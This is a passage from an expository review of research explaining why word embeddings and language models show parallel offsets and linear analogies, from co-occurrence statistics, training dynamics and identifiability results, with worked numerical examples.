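In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why the ratios might match. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is feminine or an adjective, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it.

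For example, suppose that a shared form (both base or both comparative) makes two words occur together 1.6 times as often as chance, and different forms 0.4 times. A shared stem gives a factor of 1.5 and different stems a factor of 0.5. Because the attributes are independent, we can multiply the factors:

| Word | near *easy* | near *easier* | near *lucky* | near *luckier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
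| *easy* | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *easier* | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *lucky* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| *luckier* | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If we use the rows as word vectors, the two comparative offsets have a cosine of 0.6. If we first take logarithms, both offsets become (−1.39, 1.39, −1.39, 1.39). The logarithm turns the product of the two factors into a sum, so the stem's contribution cancels when we subtract.

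This model also explains why short vectors can be enough. With d attributes, the table of logarithms has rank at most d + 1, however many words there are. Every word vector is a constant plus a separate contribution from each attribute, so changing one attribute always gives the same offset. An inflection with three forms, such as degree, works the same way if we treat it as an attribute with three values. The comparative and superlative offsets are then each constant, but they need not be parallel.

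Korchinski and colleagues reject Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, the PMI table would have a set of equal eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia the eigenvalues vary widely. Earlier work had also found that the directions with the largest eigenvalues separate words by meaning, which would be surprising if no direction were special.

They tested the model on the Google questions, using vectors computed from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. Vectors based on the logarithms of the ratios were more accurate than vectors based on the raw ratios, as the model predicts. Accuracy also fell very little when they erased the co-occurrences between the paired words in a relation, such as *king* and *queen*. The model explains this too, because a word's vector depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and erasing one pair changes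 only one of the many entries in each word's row of the co-occurrence matrix.

Korchinski and colleagues built the model to explain both effects, which were already known, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. They measured retrieval, not the angles between offsets. Without noise, inflection offsets in the model have a cosine of 1, whereas Fournier and colleagues measured an average of about 0.3 in word2vec. Adding noise could reconcile the two results, since the model's retrieval stayed accurate even with quite strong noise.

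Some properties are positions on a scale rather than yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied cases where two words' rate of co-occurrence, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them on such a scale. They call this translation symmetry, where "translation" means a shift along the scale, not a change of language. They proved that the vectors for the months of the year form a closed loop whose largest component is a circle.

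If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, moving one month ahead is a rotation by 30 degrees, so the offset from January to February points in the opposite direction to the offset from July to August. The same linear map therefore takes each month to the next, but no constant offset does.

The predicted shapes for months and historical years matched those in word vectors and in a language model. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, because words such as *ski* also carry information about the season. When they tried to recover the circle from a few other words alone, strongly seasonal words were enough but number words were not. These results are good evidence that the structure depends on many words at once. They also suggest that co-occurrence statistics shape language models as well as word vectors, although the proofs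 cover only word vectors.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the approach to categories such as *bird* and *animal*. Words closer in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often. They derive from this that the leading directions first separate plants from animals and then make finer distinctions, and they find the same pattern in word2vec vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. They argue that the nearly perpendicular category directions Park's group found could come from word statistics, without serving any function in the model. Neither study tested inflection or translation between languages.

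### Hidden properties and the effect of training

Language models predict a word from a whole context, so a theory based on pairs of words is at best incomplete for them. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that each token corresponds to a unique combination of hidden yes-or-no properties. A context fixes some of these properties and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

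Their first result follows from the fact that the log-odds between two words equal the dot product of their offset with the final layer's hidden state. If the log-odds of *queen* over *king* and of *woman* over *man* are the same in every context that leaves gender open, the two offsets have the same dot product with each of those contexts' hidden states. The offsets are therefore equal within the subspace those hidden states span.

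The condition holds exactly if the properties are independent, but real superlatives violate it, as the earlier comparison of *best* and *fewest* showed. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language in general, so they look for a second cause in training.

That cause comes from contexts that do fix the property. If a context allows only superlatives, the ideal log-odds of *easiest* over *easy* are infinite, so training keeps lengthening the offset in the direction that raises them. Suppose that hidden states are at (1, 0) for contexts requiring a superlative and at (−1, 0) for contexts requiring a base form. Two offsets start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. Training changes only their first entry, because the second has no effect on the predictions. Their cosine rises to 0.6 when they reach (2, 1) and (2, −1), and to 0.98 at (10, 1) and (10,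 −1).

Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely, assuming an exponential loss and fixed hidden states. But convergence can be very slow. In this example, the first entry grows with the logarithm of training time, so with a small, constant learning rate it takes over 3,000 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 2. Real contexts also rarely rule out a word form completely, so the growth would stop earlier.

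In simulations with three to seven properties, the average cosine between unembedding offsets was 0.97 or higher, even though the properties depended on one another at random. The offsets also aligned with the corresponding differences between hidden states, as the theory predicts when the model learns both together.

Jiang and colleagues looked for this alignment in LLaMA-2 by comparing the average hidden-state difference between sentences and their translations with the average unembedding offsets from Park and colleagues' 27 transformations. The French-to-Spanish difference had higher cosine similarity with related unembedding directions than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Because both vectors are averages, the result is not evidence that individual words have parallel translation offsets.

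Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive constant offsets from the form of the hidden state, however the model was trained. They represent "the actor will see the chef" as a sum with one term each for the subject, verb and object. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* changes only the subject term, so the offset between the two hidden states is the same for any verb and object.

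The offsets between such sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 in ModernBERT, an embedding model. Sums of this kind explained over 90% of the variance in the three embedding models and over 60% in the three language models. If a model stored a word's stem and ending separately, inflections would also have constant offsets by the same argument. But the study only tested replacing whole words, and it doesn't explain why training would produce a sum.

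### Why offsets can remain only partly parallel

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a simple network exactly and found that training can end with offsets that are only partly parallel. Their network learns about objects that come in two shapes and two colours, but the mathematics is the same for two adjectives with two forms each.

Any four vectors of this kind are the sum of an average, a part for the form, a part for the stem, and an interaction, which is whatever depends on the combination of the two. Call the form part S and the interaction T. The comparative offset is 2(S + T) for one adjective and 2(S − T) for the other. If S and T are perpendicular, as Yang and colleagues assume, the cosine between the offsets is

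(|S|² − |T|²) / (|S|² + |T|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |T|² / |S|²

For example, if S has length 2 and T has length 1, then ν is ¼ and the cosine is 0.6. The vectors that the network receives as input have their own value of ν, and so do the targets it learns to produce. Yang and colleagues proved that at the end of training the internal vectors have

ν = √(ν of the inputs × ν of the targets)

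The offsets become exactly parallel if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. If the network instead receives each word only as a position in a list, as word2vec does, the input offsets of different adjectives are perpendicular (ν = 1). If the targets then have ν = ¼, which gives a cosine of 0.6, the internal vectors end with ν = ½ and a cosine of only 0.33. More training would not bring the offsets closer to parallel.

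The formula applies to a two-layer linear network with squared error and an output layer that is always at its optimum, so we can't use it to calculate cosines for word2vec or a language model. It does show that directions can be imperfectly parallel even without noise or stopping training too early. In a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the cosine also levelled off well below 1, and it did not rise steadily. The limit is 1 in the theory of Jiang and colleagues, but under different assumptions.

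### Models that make the same predictions

Theories about text and training explain why offsets might be parallel in many models, but not whether they must be. Marconato and colleagues asked which properties the vectors of two language models must share if the models assign the same probability to every next token in every context.

If the two models have the same number of dimensions, and both the hidden states and the unembedding offsets of one of them span its whole space, then the models' hidden states and offsets differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. As noted earlier, such a change keeps parallel offsets parallel.

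If the vectors don't span the space, part of them has no effect on the predictions. For example, we can give the toy superlatives a third coordinate, with *easy* at (2, 1, 0), *easiest* at (4, 5, 0), *lucky* at (1, 5, 0) and *luckiest* at (3, 9, 0). Both offsets are (2, 4, 0). If the third entry of every hidden state is 0, we can move *luckiest* to (3, 9, 10) without changing any probability. The offset from *lucky* to *luckiest* becomes (2, 4, 10), and its cosine with the other offset falls from 1 to 0.41.

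Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products. These parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, even if the full vectors do not. In the example, the part of each unembedding offset that affects the dot products is its first two entries.

Inside this subspace, parallel offsets have a meaning that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Two offsets are parallel there if and only if there is a nonzero number β such that, in every context,

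log [P(easiest) / P(easy)] = β log [P(luckiest) / P(lucky)]

If β is 1.5, for example, a context that makes *luckiest* 4 times as probable as *lucky* makes *easiest* 8 times as probable as *easy*. The equation contains only probabilities, so if it holds for one model, it holds for the other. The offsets can differ in any way outside the subspace without affecting the probabilities.

The earlier example of *good : best* and *few : fewest* ruled out a positive β. A negative β is also ruled out, because both base forms should be more common than their superlatives after "very". So no model that predicts these words correctly can have exactly parallel offsets for the two pairs.

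A similar guarantee applies to linear maps. Suppose that, in one model, adding the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The relation is then also linear in every model with the same predictions, provided it lies within the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. The guarantee covers final hidden states before and after the question, so it does not directly apply to the maps of Hernandez and colleagues, which start from a middle layer.

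### Why real models go beyond the guarantee

Researchers find roughly parallel offsets in whole vectors, not just in the subspace that the theorem covers, and often see them in plots of the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside the subspace would dominate such plots and hide the parallelism. These distortions must therefore be small in models whose plots show parallel offsets.

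A language model has hidden states for an enormous number of contexts, so they may span the whole space rather than all lie in a smaller subspace. Even then, nearly identical predictions don't guarantee nearly parallel offsets, because a direction can matter for exact equality of the predictions while having almost no effect on them. If the third entry of the hidden states in the example were 0.001 instead of 0, moving *luckiest* to (3, 9, 10) would change its log-odds by only 0.01, but the cosine would still fall to 0.41.

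Training is another possible reason, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that the algorithm or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models. Plain gradient descent would have such an effect on unembeddings. Each update to an unembedding is a weighted sum of hidden states, so if every hidden state has a third entry of 0, the third entry of *luckiest* keeps its starting value. If that value is small, the distortion remains small. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's numbers slightly at each step, would reduce it further. The mechanism that Jiang and colleagues describe could also make the remaining parts of the offsets more parallel.

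Real models never meet the theorem's conditions exactly. They learn from different text, and many use different tokenizers, whereas the theorem requires a shared vocabulary. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, also gives every possible text a probability above zero, so no model can match a real distribution in which some texts never occur. Similar directions in different models are more likely to come from patterns shared across their training text and similar training methods than from identical predictions.

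*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the data and the training method can matter. They trained small transformers on two sets of invented entities, with the same relations among the entities in each set. The training data also included some of the pairs that match each entity to its counterpart in the other set, so the task was like learning to translate from an incomplete dictionary. The models that succeeded on the missing pairs did so by adding roughly the same vector to every entity.

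This ability usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned the given facts and how to combine them, and some models later lost it. It didn't appear when there were too few distinct relations or when 90% of the counterpart pairs were missing. Moderate weight decay made it appear earlier, but strong weight decay prevented it. Models of width 128 or 256 were more likely to acquire it than models of width 64 or 512. The models that failed gave different answers for the missing pairs, so they don't contradict the theorem of Marconato and colleagues. But they do show that a transformer can learn all the counterpart pairs it sees without learning a shared offset that works for new ones.
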